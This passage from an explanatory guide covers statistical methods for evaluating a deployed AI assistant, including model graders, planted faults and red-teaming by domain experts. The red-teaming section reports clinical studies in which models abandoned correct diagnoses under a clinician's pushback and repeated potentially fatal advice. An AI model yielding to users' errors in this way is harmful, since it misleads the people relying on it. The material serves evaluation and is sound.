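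The interval also covers only the uncertainty from reading a sample instead of every output. If reviewers overlook a fifth of the omitted exclusions, the whole range is too low, and the insurer needs a separate correction like the one for an imperfect model grader. Published figures often come with even less information about their uncertainty. According to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, common ways of analyzing benchmark results can rely on unstated assumptions and fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

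### When nobody has seen the failure

Suppose the insurer's greatest fear is a letter that reveals another customer's personal details, and none of the 300 letters does. If such leaks occur in a share p of all letters, the chance that n random letters contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean sample, at the 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

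p = 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 300 clean letters, it gives an upper bound of 1%, or 200 leaks a month. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

The bound falls only in proportion to the number of letters read. After 3,000 letters with no leaks, it is 0.1%, or at most 20 leaks a month. To lower it to one leak a month, reviewers would have to read 60,000 letters, three months' entire output, without finding a leak.

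However, an upper bound on a failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such bounds in further calculations to be conservative can backfire. Suppose the insurer feared ten different failures and saw none of them in its 300 letters. Adding their 1% bounds would give 10% of letters, more than the entire observed error rate. But since none of the ten appeared, the same letters also put a bound of 1% on all ten combined.

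The paper's alternative is to start with what the organization already knows and update it with the sample. If the insurer starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 300 clean letters lead to an expected rate of about 0.33%, or 66 leaks a month. Suppose instead that an earlier version leaked details in one of 2,000 letters, and the insurer counts that record as equally good evidence about the current version. The expected rate falls to 1 in 2,300, or about nine leaks a month. The best guess depends heavily on whether the old record still applies. It may not after a change of model or instructions, so the insurer would do better to report the bound and the best guess separately and state the assumption behind the guess.

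### The chance of catching a rare failure

The same arithmetic works in the other direction. If a failure occurs in a share p of letters, a random sample of n will include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a chance c of seeing it at least once, reviewers need

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate | Letters a month | Chance that 300 letters include one | Letters needed for a 95% chance | Letters needed for a 99.99% chance |
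|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 95% | 299 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 26% | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 3% | 29,956 | 92,099 |

For 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs in 0.01% of outputs, a tester needs about 92,100 prompts. In a guest article for AI Verify Foundation's report on the Singapore pilot, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI gives a widely circulated figure of approximately 10,000 for each category of risk, but that many prompts would catch the failure with a probability of about 63%.

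The mistake probably arises because 10,000 prompts will contain one such failure on average. But some runs will contain two or three, and about 37% of testers who ran 10,000 prompts would see none and might conclude that the application was safe. The article's figure would be about right for a failure ten times as common.

Mohiuddin argued that brute-force testing is impractical, and the argument is stronger with the correct number. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases. With 300 random cases, a tester had about a 3% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

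*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem at the scale of AI companies, which test models on hundreds or thousands of requests and then serve billions. It also reports that many requests produce a bad answer on only a small fraction of attempts. A claim that produced a good letter once might therefore produce a bad one on another attempt, so the insurer could learn something by generating ten letters for each of its 300 claims. But these 3,000 letters would still come from only 300 claims. If a failure occurs only when a customer has, say, two policies and a recent change of address, the letters would contain no examples of it unless one of the 300 customers had both.

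### Errors of a kind nobody has listed

The calculations so far concern failures that somebody has thought of. A random sample can also roughly indicate how many errors would be of a kind not yet in the inventory.

In the insurer's sample, three kinds of error appeared exactly once. Dividing three by the 300 letters in the sample gives the Good-Turing estimate that about 1% of future letters should contain a kind of error not seen in the sample. That is around 200 letters a month, or one in nine of the faulty letters. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, used this method to estimate the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a new species, and credited the formula to Alan Turing.

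The formula works because any of the 300 letters could equally well have come last. Three of them have an error that appears in no other letter, while each of the other 297 matches at least one other letter, counting two letters with no error as a match. The last letter would have shown something new only if it was one of those three, so the chance of that was about 3 in 300. The chance for the next letter should be almost the same.

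Software testers use the estimate too. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests a program by automatically feeding it huge numbers of semi-random inputs to make it crash. In one test, a fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs on an image-reading library in 12 hours without finding a crash, but 447 paths through the library's code had come up only once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives about a 7-in-a-million chance that the next input would take a new path. After another 12 hours, that chance was below one in a million. Because an undiscovered crash would lie on an undiscovered path, Böhme treats the chance of finding a new path as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new crash.

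The insurer has far less data. Good notes that the results apply better when more kinds have been seen once, and the insurer has only three. One more would raise the estimate by a third. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds whatever the mix of kinds. For 300 letters and 95% confidence, it puts the true share of letters with new kinds of error within about 30 percentage points of the estimate. That range is too wide to be useful here, since this share can't exceed the share of letters with any error, which the Wilson interval puts below about 13%.

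A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds of error are missing from the inventory, rather than how many letters they affect. It divides the square of the number of kinds seen once by double the number seen twice. The insurer has three kinds seen once and one seen twice (unapproved promises), which gives an estimate of 4.5 missing kinds. If reviewers had drawn one fewer letter with an unapproved promise, no kind would have been seen twice and the formula would have required dividing by zero. The sample is too small for anyone to act on the estimate.

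The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the sample is random and that each letter is of exactly one kind, which is true of the insurer's 300. Böhme has a second model for inputs that belong to several kinds. Under that model, dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of letters gives the expected number of new kinds in the next letter, which is at least as high as the chance of finding any new kind in it.

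The result also depends on how finely reviewers divide the errors. If they had recorded each of the seven wrong dates and amounts as a separate kind, ten kinds would have appeared once, and the estimate for the same letters would have risen from 1% to 3.3%. As long as the definitions stay fixed, the insurer can watch the estimate fall as reviewers read more letters and use it as a numerical measure for the saturation rule.

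In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) apply similar reasoning to the situations a system meets, measuring the share of cases that belong to groups with fewer than some minimum number of examples. When they grouped 275 hospital admissions by the start of the main diagnosis code, about 95% fell in groups with fewer than five examples. That figure partly reflects the small sample and the choice of groups, since finer groups raise the share just as finer error categories do. The insurer can still make the same tally for types of claim. If a tenth of its letters concern types that reviewers have seen fewer than five times, the overall error rate could hide very poor performance on that tenth.

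### Reading more of the letters that can do the most harm

A simple random sample mostly contains routine letters. Suppose 18,000 of the month's letters accept a claim and 2,000 deny one, and that errors in denials do more harm because they can make a customer miss the chance to appeal. A random sample of 300 would include only about 30 denials. If five of those were faulty, the Wilson interval for the error rate in denials would run from 7% to 34%.

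The insurer can instead draw separate random samples from the two groups, which is stratified sampling. Here it reads 150 letters from each:

| | Acceptances | Denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in the month | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Letters read | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Faulty letters found | 12 | 27 | 39 |
| Error rate in the sample | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Estimated faulty letters in the month | 1,440 | 360 | 1,800 |

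The interval for denials is now 13% to 25%. But the 13% in the last column is not the insurer's error rate, because half the sample consists of denials and only a tenth of the month's letters do. To recover the overall rate, the insurer weights each group by its share of the month's letters:

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 18% = 9%

Each acceptance in the sample represents 120 letters, and each denial about 13. The margin of error for the overall rate is now about 4 percentage points either way instead of 3.2, because reviewers read fewer of the acceptances that make up most of the mail.

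How to divide the 300 letters depends on the insurer's goal. To estimate the overall error rate most precisely, it should sample each group in proportion to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p its error rate. With the rates above, that means 259 acceptances and 41 denials. If the insurer cares about total harm, and judges an error in a denial to be ten times as harmful, it multiplies N√(p(1 − p)) for denials by ten, which gives 117 acceptances and 183 denials. The error rates aren't known in advance, but the insurer can use last month's. Pal and colleagues similarly give a version of their measure that weights each thinly covered situation by its consequences.

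Reweighting also works for other selection rules, provided the insurer knows every letter's chance of selection and none has a chance of zero. For example, reviewers could read every letter that software flags as suspicious and a random 1% of the rest, then count each unflagged letter they read as 100. If they read only flagged letters, they couldn't learn about the others by reweighting. They also can't reweight the claims handler's 50 awkward claims, because they don't know each claim's chance of selection.

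### Why complaints and edits give a distorted picture

Complaints reveal some errors without any reviewing effort, but they are a poor measure of how many errors there are. An error produces a complaint only if the customer notices it, minds it and takes the trouble to write. A customer who is paid too little may do all three. One whose letter omits an exclusion has no reason to complain until the insurer refuses the repair bill, perhaps months later, and one who is paid too much may never mention it.

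Differences in how often errors lead to complaints can reverse the order of the inventory. At the sample's rates, about 800 letters a month omit an exclusion and about 467 contain a wrong date or amount. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second led to complaints, the insurer would receive 8 complaints about exclusions and 93 about dates and amounts.

Reports by staff have similar gaps. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own systems had captured cases of harm that an earlier investigation had identified. Of 266 events, the systems had missed 49%, and the status of another 16% was unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. In 46% of the missed cases, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm.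 The study didn't concern AI, but an insurer's staff could just as easily fail to report errors that don't match their idea of an error.

Feedback typed into a chatbot is also unevenly distributed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which includes a close reading of 109 conversations, found that feedback made up more than half of what users wrote in the later turns of longer conversations. A user who believes a wrong answer and leaves after one question gives no feedback.

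Edits by the staff who check drafts seem more promising, because these people know the work. But edits exist only for drafts that somebody used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the AI drafts of replies to patients. An unused draft wasn't necessarily a bad one, since the system wrote drafts for every message and 80% of the messages received no reply.

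Even when staff use a draft, their edits show only the errors they caught. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review also notes that omissions may be harder to spot. An edit log would therefore contain many of the wrong statements but fewer of the omissions, along with changes of tone that corrected no error. To learn what reaches customers, the insurer has to draw a random sample of letters after editing and check them against the claim files.

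Complaints and edits are still valuable for discovery, since one complaint about a leaked address is enough to add the failure to the inventory.

### Very rare failures and new kinds of case

Random sampling takes a lot of reading when a failure is severe but very rare. If two letters a month reveal another customer's details, reviewers need to read about 30,000 letters, everything the assistant writes in six weeks, for a 95% chance of seeing one. At five minutes a letter, that takes about 2,500 hours, compared with 25 hours for the usual 300 letters. Ordinary software may be able to check every letter for some of these failures, such as an address that doesn't belong to the customer. For others, it makes more sense for experts to search the cases where they expect trouble.

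Reading more of this year's letters can't show how the application will handle claims under a policy that the insurer starts selling next year. The Good-Turing estimate of 1% has the same limit, because it applies only to further letters from the same mix of claims and the same version of the application. Jones and colleagues note that trial data from real users can reduce the mismatch between testing and deployment but doesn't deal with changes over time. Methods for monitoring an application after launch are still unsettled. In three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring, including field studies and incident tracking.

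The insurer could catch new faults sooner, with little extra work, by reading 75 letters a week instead of 300 in one batch each month. If a new policy caused a fault in 1% of all letters, reviewers would have a 53% chance of seeing it in the first week and a 95% chance within four. But a leak that affected only two letters a month would have about a one-in-three chance of turning up in a year of these samples.

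## Using a language model to grade outputs

The insurer's reviewers read 300 of the 20,000 letters its assistant writes each month, so the frequencies in the inventory come from 1.5% of the output. A model grader, which is a language model instructed to judge another model's output, can read the rest. This method is often called LLM-as-a-judge. The grader also makes mistakes, and a deployer has to measure them before using its verdicts to estimate frequencies.

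### Building a grader for one failure mode

Husain and Shankar's guide, *AI Evals*, recommends a separate pass-or-fail grader for each failure mode that needs judgment. A grader for omitted exclusions would receive the inventory's definition of that failure and a few letters with the expert's verdicts. It also needs the policy and the claim, as a human reviewer would.

Many failure modes don't need a language model as a grader. Ordinary software can check dates and amounts, and some failures disappear once the application's instructions mention them. The guide advises trying these simpler options first, because each grader needs expert labels and weekly maintenance.

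For each grader, an expert labels 100 to 200 outputs and divides them into three sets. The first set, 10% to 20% of the outputs, contains examples that may go into the grader's instructions. The second, 40% to 45%, is a development set, which the developer uses to find where the grader disagrees with the expert and improve the instructions. After many rounds, the instructions may fit the development set too closely, so the grader's score on it would overstate how well the grader performs. The developer therefore keeps the remaining outputs as a test set and doesn't use them until the end.

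The guide suggests 30 to 50 failing outputs in each of the development and test sets. At an omission rate of 4%, the insurer would have to read 1,500 to 2,500 random letters to find enough omitted exclusions for both sets, so it will probably search for them instead. But if it searches with an early version of the grader, the test set will contain only omissions that the grader can already detect, and the final score will be too high.

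### Correcting the count

A grader's accuracy needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of faulty letters that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound letters that it passes. (Some papers count a correct output as the "positive" result, which swaps the two.)

The flagged letters are a mixture of real faults and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

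Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. Suppose the insurer's graders together flag 12% of the month's letters for at least one error, with a combined sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 95%. The corrected rate is 0.07 / 0.80, or 8.75%.

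| | Faulty letters | Sound letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,488 | 912 | 2,400 |
| Passed | 262 | 17,338 | 17,600 |
| Total | 1,750 | 18,250 | 20,000 |

The graders pass 95% of sound letters, but about 38% of their flags are false because sound letters far outnumber faulty ones. The share of false flags is higher for rarer errors. If 0.7% of letters contained an unapproved promise, and a grader for such promises had the same accuracy, about nine in ten of its flags would be false.

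The correction also depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 7.6%. If the graders flagged only 4% of letters, the formula would give a negative rate, which is a sign that the measured specificity is too low or the sample is too small.

### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Suppose the insurer tested the graders on 300 new, randomly chosen letters. Reviewers found 27 faulty letters, and the graders flagged 23 of them. The graders also flagged 14 of the 273 sound letters. Their sensitivity is therefore about 85% and their specificity about 95%.

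But the same 300 letters already give a direct estimate of the error rate, 9%, with a margin of 3.2 percentage points. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 3.4 points. Grading another 19,700 letters made the estimate slightly less precise because the formula uses the human labels only to estimate how accurate the graders are, not to estimate the error rate directly.

Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. In its simplest form, it takes the graders' flagged rate on the unread letters and subtracts the amount by which they overcounted on the letters people read. They flagged 37 of those 300 letters and reviewers found 27 faulty, so the estimate is 12% − 10/300, or 8.7%. A tuned version starts from the human result and adjusts it:

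true rate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate on unread letters − flagged rate on read letters)

λ sets how much weight the graders get. At 0 they have no influence, and at 1 the result is the simple version. The insurer gets the most precise result at about 0.6.

| Method | Estimated error rate | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 human labels alone | 9.0% | 3.2 points |
| Correction formula | 8.75% | 3.4 points |
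| Prediction-powered inference | 8.7% | 2.8 points |
| Tuned version | 8.8% | 2.3 points |

To reach a margin of 2.3 points without the graders, reviewers would have to read about 575 letters.

The ordering holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples even the simple version is more precise than the correction formula unless the grader is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, with human labels for 10% of the data. The tuned version's intervals were about a third as wide as the correction formula's. With some graders, intervals based on the raw verdicts never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

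Lee and colleagues point out that the correction formula can stay accurate when the error rate changes. Suppose the true error rate doubles to 17.5% next month and the insurer reuses its old human labels. The graders now flag 19% of letters. The correction formula gives the right answer, 17.5%, but simple prediction-powered inference gives 15.7% and the tuned version 13%, because both assume that the old labeled letters are typical of the new ones. The correction formula assumes only that sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. That assumption could fail too, for instance if the new errors are subtler. The safest course is to label some fresh random letters every month and use the tuned version. Reviewers should choose those letters without regard to what they have just found. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of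 prediction-powered inference assume this.

A deployer comparing two models needs to be careful about using one set of labels for both. A grader may be better at spotting one model's errors than the other's, which would look like a difference between the models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the grader's accuracy on each model, with confidence intervals.

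### Planting faults to see what each check catches

A deployer can test the grader on rare failures by creating them deliberately rather than waiting for them to occur. The insurer could take 50 sound letters, delete the exclusion from each and count how many the grader flags. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, ran a large experiment of this kind on AI agents that look up test results and place orders in a simulated patient records system.

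Ghafouri began with 193 correct runs, some by agents and some scripted, and made 416 copies with one planted fault each. Six open models then graded the originals and the copies separately. Including the originals matters because a grader that flagged every run would catch every fault and still be useless. The benchmark's own grader, which compares answers with a reference and applies rules to orders, also checked the copies, as did a rule-based checker that inspects the steps of a run and doesn't need the reference answers.

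| Planted fault | Copies | Benchmark grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Test result misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
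| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The benchmark grader did best overall but accepted every run with a skipped lab check because the final order looked the same. The rule-based checker could not detect a wrong code. The models did worst on misreported test results. In nine of 40 reviewed verdicts that had passed a run as safe, the explanation mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record. Instructions that count any mismatch as a failure might catch some of these cases.

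Together, the rule-based checker and the majority of models caught 97% of the faults, and all the faults they missed were misreported results. This combination is the most useful for deployers, who seldom have reference answers for their daily work. But Ghafouri couldn't measure how often the rule-based checker flags a sound run, because the experiment used only originals that had passed it. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones, and these were planted one at a time.

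The experiment also showed that a grader's accuracy depends heavily on the material it is given. When the models were given only the task and the final answer, they flagged about 56% of the correct runs and couldn't distinguish a faulty copy from its original. Adding the agent's actions and the system's responses reduced false alarms to between 6% and 8%. Adding the agent's reasoning as well didn't help overall, and it made misreported results harder to catch. The one medically trained model did worse than its general-purpose counterpart and missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, so a specialist label isn't a good reason to choose a grader.

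### Naming the kind of error

An inventory also has to record what kind of error each letter contains, and graders seem less reliable at identifying this. In *From Scores to Steps* (2025), Wang, Xia and colleagues had a model check other models' medical calculations, such as estimates of kidney function, and compared its verdicts on 46 sampled questions with those of medical experts.

On whether each step was right, the grader agreed with the experts 78% to 98% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Agreement on error types was lower, and people without medical expertise did better than the model on every type:

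| Error type | Model and experts | Non-experts and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 73.9% | 95.7% |
| Clinical misinterpretation | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Wrong formula | 73.4% | 89.1% |
| Wrong value taken from the notes | 75.0% | 76.1% |
| Missing value | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Rounding | 79.4% | 93.5% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to name the most obvious error, while the model checks every category. If so, some of the model's extra labels may be correct, but a deployer that wants to follow its experts' definitions can't assume they are. Also, 46 questions are too few to rank the error types by difficulty. Measuring sensitivity and specificity for each failure mode would be better than relying on one overall figure.

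### Why several graders may add little

Taking a majority vote among several graders would work very well to correct individual mistakes if those mistakes were independent. If nine such graders were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right 98% of the time.

However, models' mistakes are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The survey statisticians' adjustment for several letters from one claim also applies here. It gives the number of independent votes that would carry the same information as Kohli's panel, which is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At the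 same average correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, which might explain some of the shared errors, but even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

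A deployer can't know which grader is best until it has expert labels, and using a panel reduces the risk of picking a bad one. A panel can also beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 grader configurations for labeling online shopping data were worth only about 2.6 votes, yet together they outperformed each individual configuration. The gain was small in Ghafouri's experiment, where the difference between the share of faulty copies flagged and the share of originals flagged rose from 0.81 for the best model to about 0.85 for all six together.

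Choosing graders from different companies doesn't reliably solve the problem of shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this using readings of models' internal activity rather than their written answers. Pairing different model families reduced the correlation between errors, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed. It was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them by one method, and 8.4% and 8.9% by another. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they were related. An accurate grader plus a rule-based check therefore seems better than several similar graders.

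Agreement among one model's repeated answers is a poor sign that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. Agreement correlated only weakly with correctness, between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The questions were unusually difficult and the model is now old, so a deployer shouldn't expect that error rate on its own work. Still, getting the same verdict from a grader every time isn't enough reason to skip human review.

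Gorbett and colleagues offer a test that needs no expert labels. A deployer can ask a grader about a claim and its opposite in separate requests, such as "this letter mentions the relevant exclusion" and "this letter omits the relevant exclusion". If the grader accepts both, one verdict must be wrong. The test can't detect errors when the grader judges both claims wrongly, because the two verdicts are still consistent with each other.

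### When a grader is worth having

The strongest argument for graders is scale, especially for rare failures that someone has already defined. Reviewers would need to read about 30,000 random letters to be fairly sure of finding a leak that affects two letters a month. A grader with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity could check all 20,000 of a month's letters and flag about 1,000. If the grader's misses were independent, reviewers who read the flagged letters would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one leak. The grader would save reviewers a lot of reading, but it would be far too inaccurate to estimate the leak rate by itself.

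Graders also apply their instructions consistently over time. When Ghafouri repeated a tenth of the verdicts, 93.4% came out the same. A consistent grader can still be wrong, but its mistakes are easier to measure and correct. That measurement is no longer valid once the deployer changes the grader's model or instructions, and it may not be valid once the application changes.

Graders can catch some errors that nobody has told them to look for, contrary to the main argument against using them. Ghafouri gave the models either a general request to judge whether the run was correct and safe, a request to check each step, or a detailed safety checklist. With the same evidence available, the choice of instructions changed their ability to tell faulty runs from sound ones by at most 0.10. But any model could recognize a wrong patient or a wrong dose as bad. A general instruction can't supply a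 local rule that nobody has written down, and the errors that the Stanford checker for patient messages missed included breaches of such rules.

So human reviewers still need to read letters that the graders passed. *AI Evals* recommends including some random traces in every batch, because selecting cases with a grader favors the problems it can already detect. At the insurer's rates, a random sample of 300 passed letters would contain four or five faulty ones, any of which could reveal a failure mode missing from the inventory.

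## Red-teaming by domain experts

Some failures are too rare to show up in a random sample and too specific to the job for a model grader to recognize. People who know the work can often guess where these failures will occur, which is why the insurer's claims handler wrote 50 awkward claims instead of waiting for such cases to turn up among 20,000 letters.

Red-teaming comes from cybersecurity, where a "red team" plays the attacker, and many AI red teams still look for ways a malicious user could abuse a model. Deployers also need to know how a model fails when its users mean well. Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, told participants to assume that clinicians using a model want to help their patients. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, asked theirs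 not to add hostile commands that nobody would use in real medical care. Security specialists are good at thinking like an attacker, but finding failures in well-meant use takes people who know the work. An insurance claims handler, for example, is more likely to know which honest claims cause trouble.

### Choosing where to look

AI Verify Foundation describes two ways of choosing which harms to look for. A deployer can start from a full list of AI risks and rate how much each matters for its application, or it can start from what it and the people affected fear most. Starting from the list is easier to defend to a regulator, while starting from fears is faster but may require the deployer to justify its choices later. For example, an insurer that most fears sending a letter that causes a customer to miss the appeal deadline could work backwards to the claims that might produce such a letter.

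The written brief also matters. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and concluded that instructions implicitly limit the harms an exercise can reveal. If the insurer asks its handlers to look for wrong amounts, it will mostly learn about those. In the exercise run by Balazadeh and colleagues, a clinician in each group described their usual work, and the group then thought of tasks in it for which someone might use a model. This kept the cases realistic without specifying which harms to look for.

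### Two exercises with clinicians

In a study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Chang and colleagues brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals in groups that each had at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. The groups wrote difficult but realistic requests, some about invented patient notes full of the abbreviations and clutter of real ones. The researchers ran the 376 requests through late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access, and later through GPT-4o from September 2024. Two medical students judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

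The four versions gave 97, 62, 67 and 77 inappropriate answers respectively. All four are now old, so these counts are a poor guide to current models, but some of the failures show why it helps to have experts write the cases. One patient note listed a C-section among past operations, yet a model's answer described the patient as never having been pregnant. Other answers cited real articles that didn't support the claims attached to them.

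The wording of the request mattered too. When participants asked whether estimates of kidney function should include a correction for Black patients, the models usually answered, correctly, that this is no longer advised. But if asked for a calculation with the old formula, they usually supplied it without a warning. A deployer that tested only factual questions would have missed this failure, so it makes sense to test the tasks that staff will give the model.

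In a smaller exercise by Balazadeh and colleagues, 46 people in 12 groups took about two hours to find 32 requests that led models from 2024 or earlier to give potentially harmful answers. One participant asked which of two patients should have priority for a liver transplant, but gave a severity score for only one of them. A Llama model assumed that the other patient's score was lower and used this to justify its choice. Missing information is common in real work, so an expert can often produce a good test case just by leaving something out.

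### Changing one detail at a time

A single failure seldom reveals what caused it. To find out, the expert changes one detail, runs the case again and compares the results. Suppose a customer's policy renewed on March 1, when the deductible rose from $500 to $1,000. Her pipe burst on February 26 and she reported it on March 3. The old deductible applies, but the letter gives the new one. The claims handler tries some variations, with ten runs of each because a model's answers vary:

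| Version of the claim | Letters with the wrong deductible |
|---|---|
| Pipe burst before renewal, reported after it | 9 of 10 |
| Pipe burst before renewal, reported before it | 0 of 10 |
| Pipe burst after renewal, reported after it | 0 of 10 |
| Theft before renewal, reported after it | 8 of 10 |

The failure seems to occur for any kind of loss when the policy renews with a different deductible after the loss but before it is reported. The handler can now record this trigger in the inventory, along with the original claim, the faulty sentence, the correct amount and the version of the application.

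This method can also reveal unequal treatment. Chang and colleagues describe requests that were identical except for the patient's race, gender or name. The plan for a White patient who had fallen included pain management, but the plan for a Black patient did not. A reviewer who saw only the second plan might have noticed the omission but could not have connected it with race.

### When the user is wrong

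Staff often tell a model what they think before asking for its view. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how this affects the answers, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, then received the case again with a clinician's opinion and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one version, the opinion came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. In the other, it omitted the correct diagnosis and recommended steps an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest, some of them dangerous. The researchers ran each version 20 times.

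The misleading opinion reduced the share of runs in which the model listed the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5 it was 10.4 points without extended reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings. Models also repeated the dangerous advice, including steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps in at least one run, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest 11%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the results varied so widely that a deployer has good reason to run the comparison on its own application.

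The expert's opinion raised the share by 20.4 points, compared with a loss of 5.4. But the expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from copying. Much of the benefit may therefore have gone to clinicians who didn't need help.

Testing only with wrong opinions would also miss a model's resistance to correction. In another part of the study, the clinician argued for a particular diagnosis after the model had chosen one. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but when it was wrong and the clinician was right, it accepted the correction in only 26% to 28% of runs. The insurer should therefore write its cases in pairs, with a handler's note that wrongly calls one claim covered and a note that rightly calls another covered.

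### Three cases from Singapore

Experts can write only a limited number of test cases by hand. In the Singapore pilot, some testers used software to produce more. The organizers didn't ask for the test results, so the three examples below are better evidence of how to test than of what the applications got wrong.

AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes tests of AskMax, a chatbot that answers travelers' questions about Singapore's Changi Airport. The testing firm Guardrails AI invented types of user with help from the airport's business staff, then used software to generate about 100 conversations per topic. Automated graders checked for made-up facts, offensive language and over-refusal (declining to answer when the chatbot has the information), and reviewers checked a sample of the graders' verdicts. Recurring patterns led the team to change its priorities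 midway through. In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), Joe Chiu, an airport vice president, credits the simulation with finding cases that the airport had overlooked or tested too little.

The software based the simulated travelers' conversations on the airport's own information, so the conversations were unlikely to cover anything the airport hadn't written down. The grader for made-up facts used the same information as its reference, so it would have accepted an answer copied from an outdated page. AI Verify Foundation calls 100 conversations per topic statistically robust, but that can apply only to further conversations from the same software, because real travelers may ask quite different things.

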